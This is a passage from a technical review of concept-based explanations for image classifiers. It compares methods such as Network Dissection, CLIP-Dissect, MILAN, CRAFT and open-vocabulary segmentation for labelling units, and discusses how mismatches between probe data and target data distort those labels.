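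A high score is evidence that the unit responds to the concept, or to something that usually appears with it in generated pictures. It doesn't show that the concept occurs in the target data or that the unit affects any prediction. After a low score, researchers should look at the generated pictures to see whether the problem is with the label or the pictures.

### Whether switching off units changes the prediction

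Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, tested whether units affect the predictions of a VGG16 trained on Places365. They set the output of selected units to zero, without retraining, and measured how well the network could still distinguish each scene class from all the others. The test was balanced, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

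For "ski resort", they removed each of the 512 units in the last convolutional layer, one at a time, and ranked the units by how much accuracy fell on training photographs. They then removed groups of units and measured accuracy on validation photographs.

| Units set to zero | Accuracy for "ski resort" against all other classes | Accuracy over all 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
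| The 4 most important | 64.0% | not reported |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The 492 least important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Other classes gave similar results. Removing the 20 most important units for a class reduced its accuracy to an average of 53.0%, while removing the other 492 reduced it by an average of only 3.6 percentage points.

The four most important units for "ski resort" are labelled "snow", "mountain", "house" and "tree". These labels come from Places365 photographs rather than a borrowed dataset. Bau and colleagues conclude that the network breaks scene recognition down into simpler problems, such as detecting snow. The experiment is strong evidence that these units matter for recognising ski resorts in particular. But the accuracies would have been the same if the "snow" unit had been labelled "cloud", so the names need separate evidence.

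Bau and colleagues tested one unit's label on ImageNet, which was not used to choose the label. Unit 150 is labelled "airplane", with an IoU of 9.0% on the Places365 photographs. On ImageNet, a simple threshold on the unit's highest activation distinguished airliners and warplanes from other objects with a balanced accuracy of 85.6%, so the label holds there too. Researchers could test many labels from ADE20K and Pascal in the same way, because ImageNet has many object classes.

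Showing that a unit affects a prediction doesn't show that the concept does. Bau and colleagues changed the pixels of a ski resort photograph too slightly for people to notice, but the network then classified it as a bedroom. The units for snow, mountains, houses and trees became less active, and units for beds, heads and sofas became more active in parts of the picture that showed none of these things. The prediction followed the units' activity even though the photograph still showed a ski resort.

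Researchers could switch off the "snow" unit and measure how the "ski resort" score changes for ski resort photographs with and without snow. If the unit's label is right, the score should fall mainly in photographs with snow. This test requires snow labels for only a few hundred target photographs.

Kumar and Ahuja, in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, object to deletion as a test of faithfulness. Setting activations to zero to remove one concept may affect others too, and it can produce combinations of activations that no real image produces, on which the network may behave very differently from normal. This objection is serious when researchers remove 492 of 512 units. It is less convincing when they remove only the 20 most important units, because doing so reduced accuracy over all classes by only 0.7 percentage points, and a general malfunction would have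 affected the other classes too.

If removing a unit has no effect, other units may be doing the same job. Bau and colleagues found several units for some concepts, including "airplane". Researchers should therefore remove all the units with a given label before concluding that the network doesn't use the concept.

### Adding or removing the concept in a target image

The most direct test is to change the concept in a picture and nothing else. If $x_i^{+}$ and $x_i^{-}$ are versions of the same photograph with and without the concept, its average effect on the score $z_k$ of class $k$ is

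$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[z_k(x_i^{+}) - z_k(x_i^{-})\right]$$

The photographs should come from the target data, because the concept's effect may depend on its surroundings. If the concept is absent from the target data, researchers can add it but not remove it.

Some concepts are easy to add to an image to see whether the network's output changes. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained networks to estimate bone age from X-rays of hands, after adding a hospital tag to all the training images of children before puberty. To confirm that a network relied on the tag, they added it to X-rays that the network had assigned to other age groups, and required that more than 85% of them now be assigned to the pre-puberty group. For comparison, they used networks in which this share was below 10%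 for every signal they tested.

A dog is harder to add to an image than a tag, because pasting one into a corn field creates unnatural edges and hides some of the corn, and either change might affect the score. Researchers could control for this by pasting a bush of the same size into the same place. If the dog and the bush have the same effect, the network is probably not responding to the dog.

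Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest using generative models to produce the two versions. The result is more realistic, but the generative model may change more than the concept. *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* illustrates this with a classifier that judges whether a face is young. In its causal model, making a person older also makes grey hair and glasses more likely, and the generated faces tend to have more wrinkles. The change in the prediction therefore combines the effect of age with the effects of everything that follows from it. To find out how the classifier responds to grey hair alone, researchers would have to keep the other features fixed.

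*Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) describes a generative model with a built-in layer of concepts that users can switch on or off. The model then alters the relevant regions and tries to preserve the rest of the picture while respecting correlations between features. Earlier diffusion-based methods were fragile because they depended on a separate classifier that had to work on noisy images. But learning a layer of concepts normally requires labelled images. If those images came from Broden, switching on "dog" might also add a sofa when the two often appear together in the dataset.

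If the edits consistently change the network's output on target photographs more than the control edits do, that is good evidence that the network responds to the concept. If convincing edits have no effect across many different photographs, the concept probably doesn't matter to the class, whatever weight an explanation assigns to it.

### Signals that nobody thought to name

Adebayo and colleagues used their networks to test whether TCAV could reveal the signals they had planted. Besides the hospital tag, they planted a pattern of stripes and a blurred background, and they also worked with knee X-rays and photographs of dog breeds. TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when these were among the concepts it tested, but it failed to detect the blur even when blur was one of those concepts.

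In tests of only the ordinary clinical concepts, the distribution of TCAV scores didn't differ significantly between networks that relied on a planted hospital tag and networks that didn't. This doesn't prove that the scores were the same, but someone who didn't already suspect the tag would have had no clear warning. The same would happen with any borrowed set of concepts that doesn't include hospital tags.

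In a study with 200 participants, Adebayo and colleagues asked people how likely they would be to recommend a dog breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The median ratings for TCAV and for a control group without explanations were as follows:

| Participants | Sound classifier, TCAV | Sound classifier, no explanation | Defective classifier, TCAV | Defective classifier, no explanation |
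|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not told about possible signals | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Told about possible signals | 3 | 3 | 2 | 4 |

Of the three kinds of explanation, participants rejected the defective classifier only with TCAV, and only when they knew what to look for. Even without that knowledge, they rated it one point lower than the sound classifier, so the explanations may have helped a little. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the more pessimistic conclusion. It proposes a measure that applies to every type of explanation and argues that some explanations may detect signals the user doesn't know about.

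These experiments used small networks and a ResNet-50 and are now mainly of historical interest. Testing a named concept still can't reveal a concept that nobody named, but researchers can at least measure how much of the output the named concepts leave unexplained.

### Whether the concepts add up to the output

Kumar and Ahuja measure the faithfulness of a whole explanation by trying to reproduce the network's output from it. Suppose an explanation consists of a value $P_{i,j}(h)$ for each concept $j$ of class $i$, computed from the activations $h$, and an importance $\alpha_{i,j}$. Their measure, called Surrogate Faithfulness (SURF), adds them up to estimate the class score:

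$$\hat{y}_i = \sum_j \alpha_{i,j}\,P_{i,j}(h)$$

They chose a simple sum because it resembles what people have to do in their heads when they connect an explanation to a prediction. The estimated scores give a probability $\hat{p}_i$ for each class, which they compare with the network's probability $p_i$:

$$\text{error} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i |p_i - \hat{p}_i|$$

They average this over the test images and separately report the error in the scores. If the network gives three classes probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and the explanation gives them 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, the error is 0.30, even though both give the first class the highest probability.

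Some earlier measures can't detect even a random explanation. Kumar and Ahuja took a ResNet-50 that classifies objects in the Caltech-101 dataset and used its own final layer as a perfect explanation. When they replaced the importances with random numbers, an earlier measure that doesn't use the importances still gave a perfect score, while the SURF error rose from 0 to 0.862. The top class was still correct for 97.5% of the images, so checking only the top class can miss large errors in an explanation.

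They then evaluated seven methods that discover their own concepts, with five concepts per class.

| Method | Images with the same top class | Error in the probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 99.2% | 0.195 |
| HU-MCD | 99.7% | 0.384 |
| MCD | 99.4% | 0.426 |
| ICE | 98.9% | 0.628 |
| CRAFT | 90.6% | 0.878 |
| ConceptSHAP | 6.3% | 0.882 |
| CDISCO | 0.2% | 0.932 |

Kumar and Ahuja conclude that none of the seven methods is faithful. This is somewhat harsh on methods such as ConceptSHAP, whose importances are Shapley values, which divide the credit for a result among the concepts and were never meant to be weights in a sum. But people who see only the concepts and their importances have nothing else to combine.

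One reason they give for the errors resembles the problem with borrowed datasets. Most of the methods find the concepts for a class using only images of that class, and those concepts describe the activations poorly when the network computes that class's score for other images. So concepts learned from one group of images may not work for another, even within a single dataset.

The benchmark doesn't include borrowed concepts, but the measure could be applied to Interpretable Basis Decomposition. Researchers would add up the concept terms without the residual and compare the sum with the network's output on Places365 photographs. The photographs wouldn't need concept labels. The error would probably be large, since the residual averaged 65.9% for a ResNet50. The measure currently works only for a network's final layer.

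A low error would show that the concept vectors account for the network's output on the target data. The names would still need a test on independent images, like the ImageNet test that the "airplane" unit passed.

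## Bringing the concepts and the target data together

Broden supplies the images, the words and the labels that connect the two. Most remedies use images from the target data instead, but they still take the words, and usually a trained model that matches words to images, from elsewhere.

### Choosing a closer probe dataset

The simplest remedy is to choose a probe dataset that resembles the training data, as Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend. They admit that the shortage of labelled datasets makes this hard, and they call for new, more diverse datasets. Because of the shortage, they could test each method on only one network.

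The advice is useful for scene classifiers, because ADE20K is closer to Places365 than Pascal is. For medical or industrial images, there may be no similar labelled dataset. The base rates and appearance of concepts in a closer dataset are also more like those in the target data, but its vocabulary may still lack the right words.

Researchers could reduce the remaining differences by giving some probe images more weight than others. Suppose the target data have as many hockey arenas as bedrooms, while the probe dataset has 400 bedrooms and four hockey arenas. To give each class a total weight of 100, each bedroom needs a weight of 0.25 and each arena a weight of 25. The effective number of images is then

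$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} = \frac{200^2}{400 \times 0.25^2 + 4 \times 25^2} \approx 16$$

The weighted dataset has the right balance, but its averages are about as noisy as those from 16 equally weighted images. Weighting also can't help with a concept that the probe dataset lacks altogether.

### Labelling the target images with a segmentation network

The 2020 version of Network Dissection, by Bau and colleagues, uses photographs from the target distribution and has another network label them. For a VGG16 trained on Places365, these are the 36,500 validation photographs, which were not used to train it. A segmentation network marks the objects, parts and materials in each photograph, and a separate program assigns colour names to the pixels. The method then labels units as in the original version, except that it counts a unit as active in the top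 1% of its activations instead of the top 0.5%.

In the last convolutional layer, the labels covered 51 object classes, 22 parts, 12 materials and eight colours.

This procedure removes the mismatch in base rates and appearance for the network being explained. Each threshold now reflects how strongly the unit responds to the kind of image that the network normally classifies. For example, the threshold for a unit that detects ice rinks is no longer set using only images without ice rinks.

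The concepts still come from another dataset, because the segmentation network learned its classes from ADE20K. Bau and colleagues report 1,825 concepts, including 1,452 parts, but this total makes the vocabulary seem larger than it is. They created 1,340 of the parts by dividing objects in each of the 335 object classes into top, bottom, left and right halves, which leaves only 112 others. Broden, by comparison, has 584 object classes and 234 parts.

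The segmentation network also makes many mistakes. Its average IoU with the correct masks is 23.4% for objects, 28.8% for parts and 54.2% for materials. These averages give rare classes as much weight as common ones, so the network may do much better on common classes such as beds and sky.

Such mistakes can lower or raise a unit's score. Suppose an object covers 1,000 pixels, and the segmentation network marks 600 of them and 400 pixels outside it. The IoU between its mask and the correct one is 600/1,400 = 0.43, so a unit that is active on exactly the object also scores 0.43. A unit that makes exactly the same mistakes as the segmentation network scores 1, which could plausibly happen when both networks learned from similar photographs.

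The segmentation network's mistakes matter most for rare concepts. Suppose 0.1% of the 36,500 photographs, about 37, contain a zebra. If the network detects a zebra in 90% of these and falsely detects a zebra in 1% of the others, it marks zebras in about 33 photographs that contain them and 365 that don't. If many of the false detections are crosswalks, a unit that detects crosswalks may still get the label "zebra", even though every image now comes from the target distribution.

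Researchers can correct an estimated base rate if they check some of the labels by hand. Let $o$ be the share of all images in which the network sees the concept, $t$ the share among images that contain it, and $f$ the share among those that don't. The true base rate is

$$b = \frac{o - f}{t - f}$$

In the zebra example, $o$ is 1.09%, $t$ is 90% and $f$ is 1%, so the formula gives 0.1%. If the researchers slightly overestimated $f$ as 1.05%, they would get 0.04%. The correction is therefore unreliable for rare concepts, though it works for common ones.

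This remedy suits Places365 because some of the ADE20K images come from Places. On X-rays or microscope images, a segmentation network trained on ADE20K would have no suitable labels and might assign almost any of the ones it has.

### Segmentation with an open vocabulary

An open-vocabulary segmentation model takes a list of words along with each image, so researchers can ask for classes that its training data never labelled. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, use such models to label units with combinations of concepts:

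1. Write a list of concepts, if necessary in several groups, such as bird species, colours and body parts.
2. For each group, have the segmentation model assign every pixel to the concept in the group that fits it best.
3. Divide each unit's activations into five ranges, from lowest to highest, with a clustering algorithm.
4. For each range, search for the combination of up to three concepts, joined by AND, OR or AND NOT, that has the highest IoU with the area where the unit's activation falls in that range.
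5. Inspect the results, add or remove concepts if necessary, and repeat.

La Rosa and Gilpin first compared the model's masks with hand-drawn ones for the 512 units of a Places365 ResNet18, using ADE20K's validation images. The average IoU was about the same. In the lowest range it was 0.212 with the model's masks and 0.219 with the hand-drawn ones, and in the highest range 0.079 and 0.070, respectively.

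Similar scores didn't always mean similar labels. In the two lowest ranges, 86% and 91% of the concepts were the same with both kinds of masks, but in the highest range only 56% were. Changing who draws the masks can therefore change almost half of the concepts, even if the network and the images stay the same.

Some of these changes were only differences in wording, such as "videoplayer" instead of "cdplayer". To find out how many, La Rosa and Gilpin looked for more general words in WordNet, a database of word meanings, and measured how often the differing concepts occurred together. They could unify 4% of all concepts using WordNet. Another 8% appeared together in more than three quarters of the relevant images, and 17% in more than half. The remaining 19% rarely or never appeared together. They attribute these last two groups mainly to missing words, since the images often shared a pattern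 that the vocabulary couldn't describe. In a few cases the segmentation model was plainly wrong, as when it marked vertical tanks as arcade machines.

### A bird classifier and a pool table

The method is meant for target data without suitable masks. La Rosa and Gilpin's example is a ResNet50 with 2,048 units that classifies the birds in CUB. They compared three ways of explaining it. The first uses ADE20K's images and hand-drawn masks. The second uses CUB images and a segmentation network limited to the classes of COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes. The third uses CUB images and an open vocabulary. The table gives the average IoU.

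| Range of activations | ADE20K images and masks | CUB images, COCO classes | CUB images, open vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 0.248 | 0.388 | 0.357 |
| 2 | 0.130 | 0.170 | 0.173 |
| 3 | 0.085 | 0.142 | 0.147 |
| 4 | 0.063 | 0.091 | 0.113 |
| 5 (highest) | 0.052 | 0.029 | 0.077 |

With ADE20K, the best-matching concepts in the highest range included "pool table", with an IoU of 0.328, and "car", with 0.22. Neither occurs in CUB. La Rosa and Gilpin describe such labels as hallucinations of the bird classifier. The unit is active on the pool tables in ADE20K, but pool tables can't explain how the network recognises birds. Readers can't detect this problem from the high score, which is more than four times the average for the open vocabulary.

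Seven units of the Places365 network also received the label "pool table" from ADE20K but not from Pascal. Perhaps a large, evenly coloured surface activates many kinds of units, including some that respond to plain backgrounds in bird photographs.

The first column isn't directly comparable with the other two because it comes from different images, and the highest IoU a unit can reach depends on how much of the images the concepts cover. Comparing the second and third columns is fairer. COCO has only one word for all birds, so the explanations in the highest range are often too general. On average, 67% of a unit's activity in this range lies inside the labelled area, but the unit is active on only 3% of that area. With the open vocabulary, the figures are 19% and 13%.

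In a study with mixed results, 100 participants rated the concepts from 1 to 5 on alignment (whether they appeared in the active areas), precision (whether they had the right level of detail), and relevance to the task.

| Network and method | Alignment | Precision | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places365, hand-drawn masks | 3.53 | 2.98 | 3.13 |
| Places365, COCO classes | 3.10 | 2.60 | 3.25 |
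| Places365, open vocabulary | 3.53 | 3.19 | 3.34 |
| CUB, ADE20K images and masks | 3.17 | 3.08 | 1.51 |
| CUB, COCO classes | 3.83 | 3.22 | 2.59 |
| CUB, open vocabulary | 3.32 | 3.27 | 4.30 |

For the bird classifier, the open vocabulary did far better on relevance, but La Rosa and Gilpin chose its concepts with bird species in mind, so people would probably find them relevant whatever the units detect. Alignment is closer to what makes an explanation correct, and on alignment the open vocabulary was only slightly better than ADE20K and worse than COCO. La Rosa and Gilpin suspect that non-experts find it hard to give the label "bird" a low score.

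### What the segmentation model adds

An open vocabulary lets researchers leave out concepts they know are absent. It can also introduce new errors, because the segmentation model has to assign every pixel to one of the listed concepts. If the list contains only bird species, the model has to label a squirrel as a bird.

La Rosa and Gilpin tried five segmentation models, and only MasQCLIP has "background" as a default option. On ADE20K, its average IoU in the lowest activation range was 0.112, compared with 0.202 to 0.226 for the other four. They attribute this difference to the background option. The lower score may be the better result, since activations in this range often match no concept.

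The choice of segmentation model also affects the scores for the highest range. In the bird classifier, they ranged from 0.042 with OpenSeed to 0.077 with CAT-Seg, although La Rosa and Gilpin had tailored the word list to CAT-Seg. OpenSeed has the same image backbone as the network limited to COCO's classes, and both learned from COCO. La Rosa and Gilpin suggest that this is why both scored low. If so, an explanation with an open vocabulary still depends on another dataset, and the relevant mismatch is now between the target data and the segmentation model's training data.

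Refining the word list can fill gaps in the vocabulary. One unit in the scene classifier seemed to detect shop windows, but ADE20K has no label for them, so the unit's explanation was "trade name", with an IoU of 0.093. The IoU rose after La Rosa and Gilpin added "shop" and "window shop" to the list. They argue that a bad suggestion does no harm, because the search discards any concept that matches the unit less well than the existing ones.

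This argument is only partly right. A new word takes pixels away from other concepts in its group, which can change their scores. And if researchers try many words and keep those that raise the score, some will have raised it by chance. So they should compute the final score on target images that they didn't use to refine the list.

### Matching units with words

CLIP-Dissect, which needs no concept labels, relies on CLIP's image encoder and text encoder, which produce vectors that can be compared with each other. The method has three steps:

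1. Compute a vector $I_i$ for each probe image and a vector $T_j$ for each word. The matrix $P$, with entries $P_{i,j} = I_i \cdot T_j$, records how well each word fits each image.
2. Run the network on the same images and average the unit's activation over each one. This gives a list of numbers, $q_k$, with one entry per image.
3. Compare $q_k$ with each column of $P$ and choose the word whose column matches it best.

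The images can come from anywhere, so researchers can use the target data. They can also use any list of words. But a good match doesn't require the concept to be present in any of the images, as a small example shows. Suppose there are four images and three words:

| Image | Unit's activation | Fit with "zebra" | Fit with "crosswalk" | Fit with "lamp" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crosswalk | 8 | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.17 |
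| Barcode | 6 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Meadow | 1 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| Kitchen | 1 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Correlation with the activation | | 0.97 | 0.93 | −0.67 |

The unit responds to stripes, but the list has no word for them. If similarity is measured by correlation, "zebra" scores highest, even though no image shows a zebra and "crosswalk" fits the first image much better. Correlation depends on how a word's fit varies between images, not on whether the word is true of any of them. CLIP-Dissect's usual measure gives more weight to the most active images, which makes this error less likely but doesn't rule it out.

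Averaging the activation over the image creates another ambiguity. If a unit responds to grass, and most of the grass in the images is in pictures of cows, "cow" may match the unit as well as "grass" does. Network Dissection can distinguish the two because it compares where the unit activates with where each concept is labelled in the image.

The tests with generated pictures suggest that doing without concept labels needn't make the descriptions of units worse. Kopf and colleagues gave CLIP-Dissect a vocabulary of the 20,000 most common English words and the names of the dataset's classes, while Inverse Recognition can only use labels that come with the images. The following table gives the average AUC for units near the end of four ImageNet networks.

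| Network | CLIP-Dissect | Inverse Recognition | MILAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.61 |
| ResNet50 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.44 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| DINO ViT-S/8 | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.59 |

CLIP-Dissect may have a slight advantage in this test because the text-to-image model that generated the pictures also uses CLIP's text encoder. If CLIP associates a word with the wrong things, both the label and the picture may reflect the error.

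A large vocabulary also includes many words that nobody can check by looking at an image. Yan and colleagues found that CLIP-Dissect gave some ResNet-50 units abstract labels such as "fostering" and "bibliographic". CLIP-Dissect also produced suitable labels that Network Dissection missed, such as "birding".

### Estimating whether a concept is present

A model can estimate the probability that a concept appears in an image, instead of measuring how well a word fits that image compared with other images. Yan and colleagues mention earlier work that does this with SigLIP, another model trained on images and text.

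This addresses the problem in the zebra example because the probability of "zebra" can be close to zero for every target image. Researchers could then remove "zebra" from the vocabulary before they label any units. A concept's average probability over all target images also estimates its base rate. As with the segmentation network, even a small rate of false alarms would distort this estimate for rare concepts, so researchers still need to check a sample by hand.

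### Describing the most active images

MILAN, which writes descriptions instead of choosing from a word list, usually works with held-out images from the target dataset, as Srivastava and colleagues explain. It takes the images that activate a unit most, masks everything except the active regions, and looks for the description $c$ with the highest value of

$$\log p(c \mid E) - \log p(c)$$

where $E$ is the set of masked images. The first term measures how likely people are to describe these images with $c$, and the second how likely they are to use $c$ for any unit. Two neural networks estimate the probabilities after training on descriptions that people wrote for other units.

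Subtracting the second term favours specific descriptions. Suppose "objects" has a probability of 0.20 for these images and 0.10 in general, while "bus windows" has 0.02 and 0.0005. The scores are $\ln 2 \approx 0.7$ and $\ln 40 \approx 3.7$, so MILAN selects "bus windows", even though people would write "objects" ten times as often.

MILAN still produces vague phrases, which may partly explain why its results in the table above are close to chance. The images match the target data, but the descriptions depend on how people described other units, which may have come from different networks and images. MILAN also considers only the strongest activations, so it can miss whatever a unit responds to more weakly.

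### Finding concepts first and naming them afterwards

Researchers can also find concepts in the images first and name them afterwards. ACE, the method from *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (2019), cuts the images of a class into segments of different sizes and runs the network on each segment. It then groups segments with similar activations and computes a TCAV score for each group. For a class such as "police van", one group might contain wheels and another lettering.

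*CRAFT* (2023) uses a matrix factorisation instead of groups. It takes crops from images of a class and collects their activations in a matrix $A$, with one row per crop. It then looks for two smaller matrices without negative entries such that

$$A \approx UW$$

Each concept is a direction in activation space, given by a row of $W$, and each row of $U$ gives the amounts of these concepts in one crop. If a crop has the amounts 2 and 0.5, its activations are roughly twice the first direction plus half the second. The amounts can't be negative, so the sum never subtracts a concept, which makes the concepts easier to interpret as parts of a picture. Sparse autoencoders use a similar sum, but with many more directions.

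All the directions come from target images, so none can represent something that never appears in those images. This removes the problem of absent concepts, as long as nobody has to name the directions. Most people need names, though, and those come from outside the target data. If the crops for one direction all show black and white stripes on a road, one person may write "crosswalk", another "stripes" and a third "road markings". These names lead to different predictions about new images, such as a striped shirt or an arrow painted on the road.

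The BERT annotators found a common pattern in 14% of sets of random sentences, so people may also find names for directions that have no clear meaning. A simple check would be to give the proposed name to someone who hasn't seen the original crops, have them select new crops that fit it, and see whether these contain more of the concept than other crops do. CLIP could propose names automatically, but that would bring back the errors CLIP makes when matching units with words.

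Another problem with ACE is that its images are unlike those the network was trained on. Although the segments come from the target data, ACE enlarges each one to the size of a full picture and fills the area around it with a plain colour. *CRAFT* uses rectangular crops, which look more natural.

### Whether machine labels depend on context

Every remedy that uses a trained labeller assumes that the labeller responds to the concept itself and not to something that usually accompanies it. Two papers from 2025 question this assumption for concept bottleneck models, which learn to predict concepts from labelled images.

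*SUB* is a benchmark of 38,400 generated pictures based on CUB, covering 33 bird species and 45 attributes. In each picture, one attribute, such as wing colour or belly pattern, differs from what is normal for the species. The models had difficulty recognising the changed attributes, as one would expect if they partly identify the species and infer its usual attributes. The normal way of preparing CUB for these models encourages this inference, because it gives all photographs of a species the same attribute labels.

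Some of the errors may occur because the pictures are artificial. Researchers could estimate how many by also testing the models on generated pictures of the same species with their normal attributes. Only the additional errors would be evidence that the models rely on the species.

*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* uses a different test, which changes parts of the input that should be irrelevant to a concept and measures whether the prediction for that concept changes. For example, if changing only a bird's tail changes the predicted beak colour, the model isn't relying on the beak alone. Many of the models failed such tests, which the paper attributes to concept predictors that can't always distinguish one concept from another.

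Together, the two papers make a strong case because they detect the same weakness in opposite ways. *SUB* changes the concept and finds that the prediction often doesn't change to match, while the other paper changes something else and finds that the prediction changes anyway. These results don't automatically apply to CLIP or to segmentation models, which learned from far more varied data. But training also rewards those models for using context, since it usually improves accuracy.

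Reliance on context is worse than random error when labelling the target data. If a labeller often marks images of sofas as containing a dog, a unit that responds to sofas may get the label "dog", and adding more target images won't correct it. Researchers can look for such errors by checking the labels on target images that show the concept without its usual surroundings, or the surroundings without the concept.

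### Comparison of the remedies

| Remedy | Source of the images | Source of the words | Remaining mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closer probe dataset | Another labelled dataset | Labels of that dataset | Missing words and any remaining difference in base rates or appearance |
| Segmentation network with fixed classes | Target data | Classes the network was trained on | Missing words and mistakes on unfamiliar images |
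| Open-vocabulary segmentation | Target data | A list written by the researchers | Pixels forced into the wrong concept, and words the model doesn't know well |
| CLIP-Dissect | Target data or any other images | Any list of words | Absent concepts that resemble something in the images, and confusion with context |
| Estimated probabilities, for example from SigLIP | Target data | Any list of words | False alarms, especially for rare concepts |
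| MILAN | Held-out target data | People's descriptions of other units | Vague or unsuitable descriptions, based only on the strongest activations |
| Concept discovery (ACE, CRAFT) | Target data, cut into pieces | People or an image-text model, after the concepts have been found | Names that don't fit the directions |
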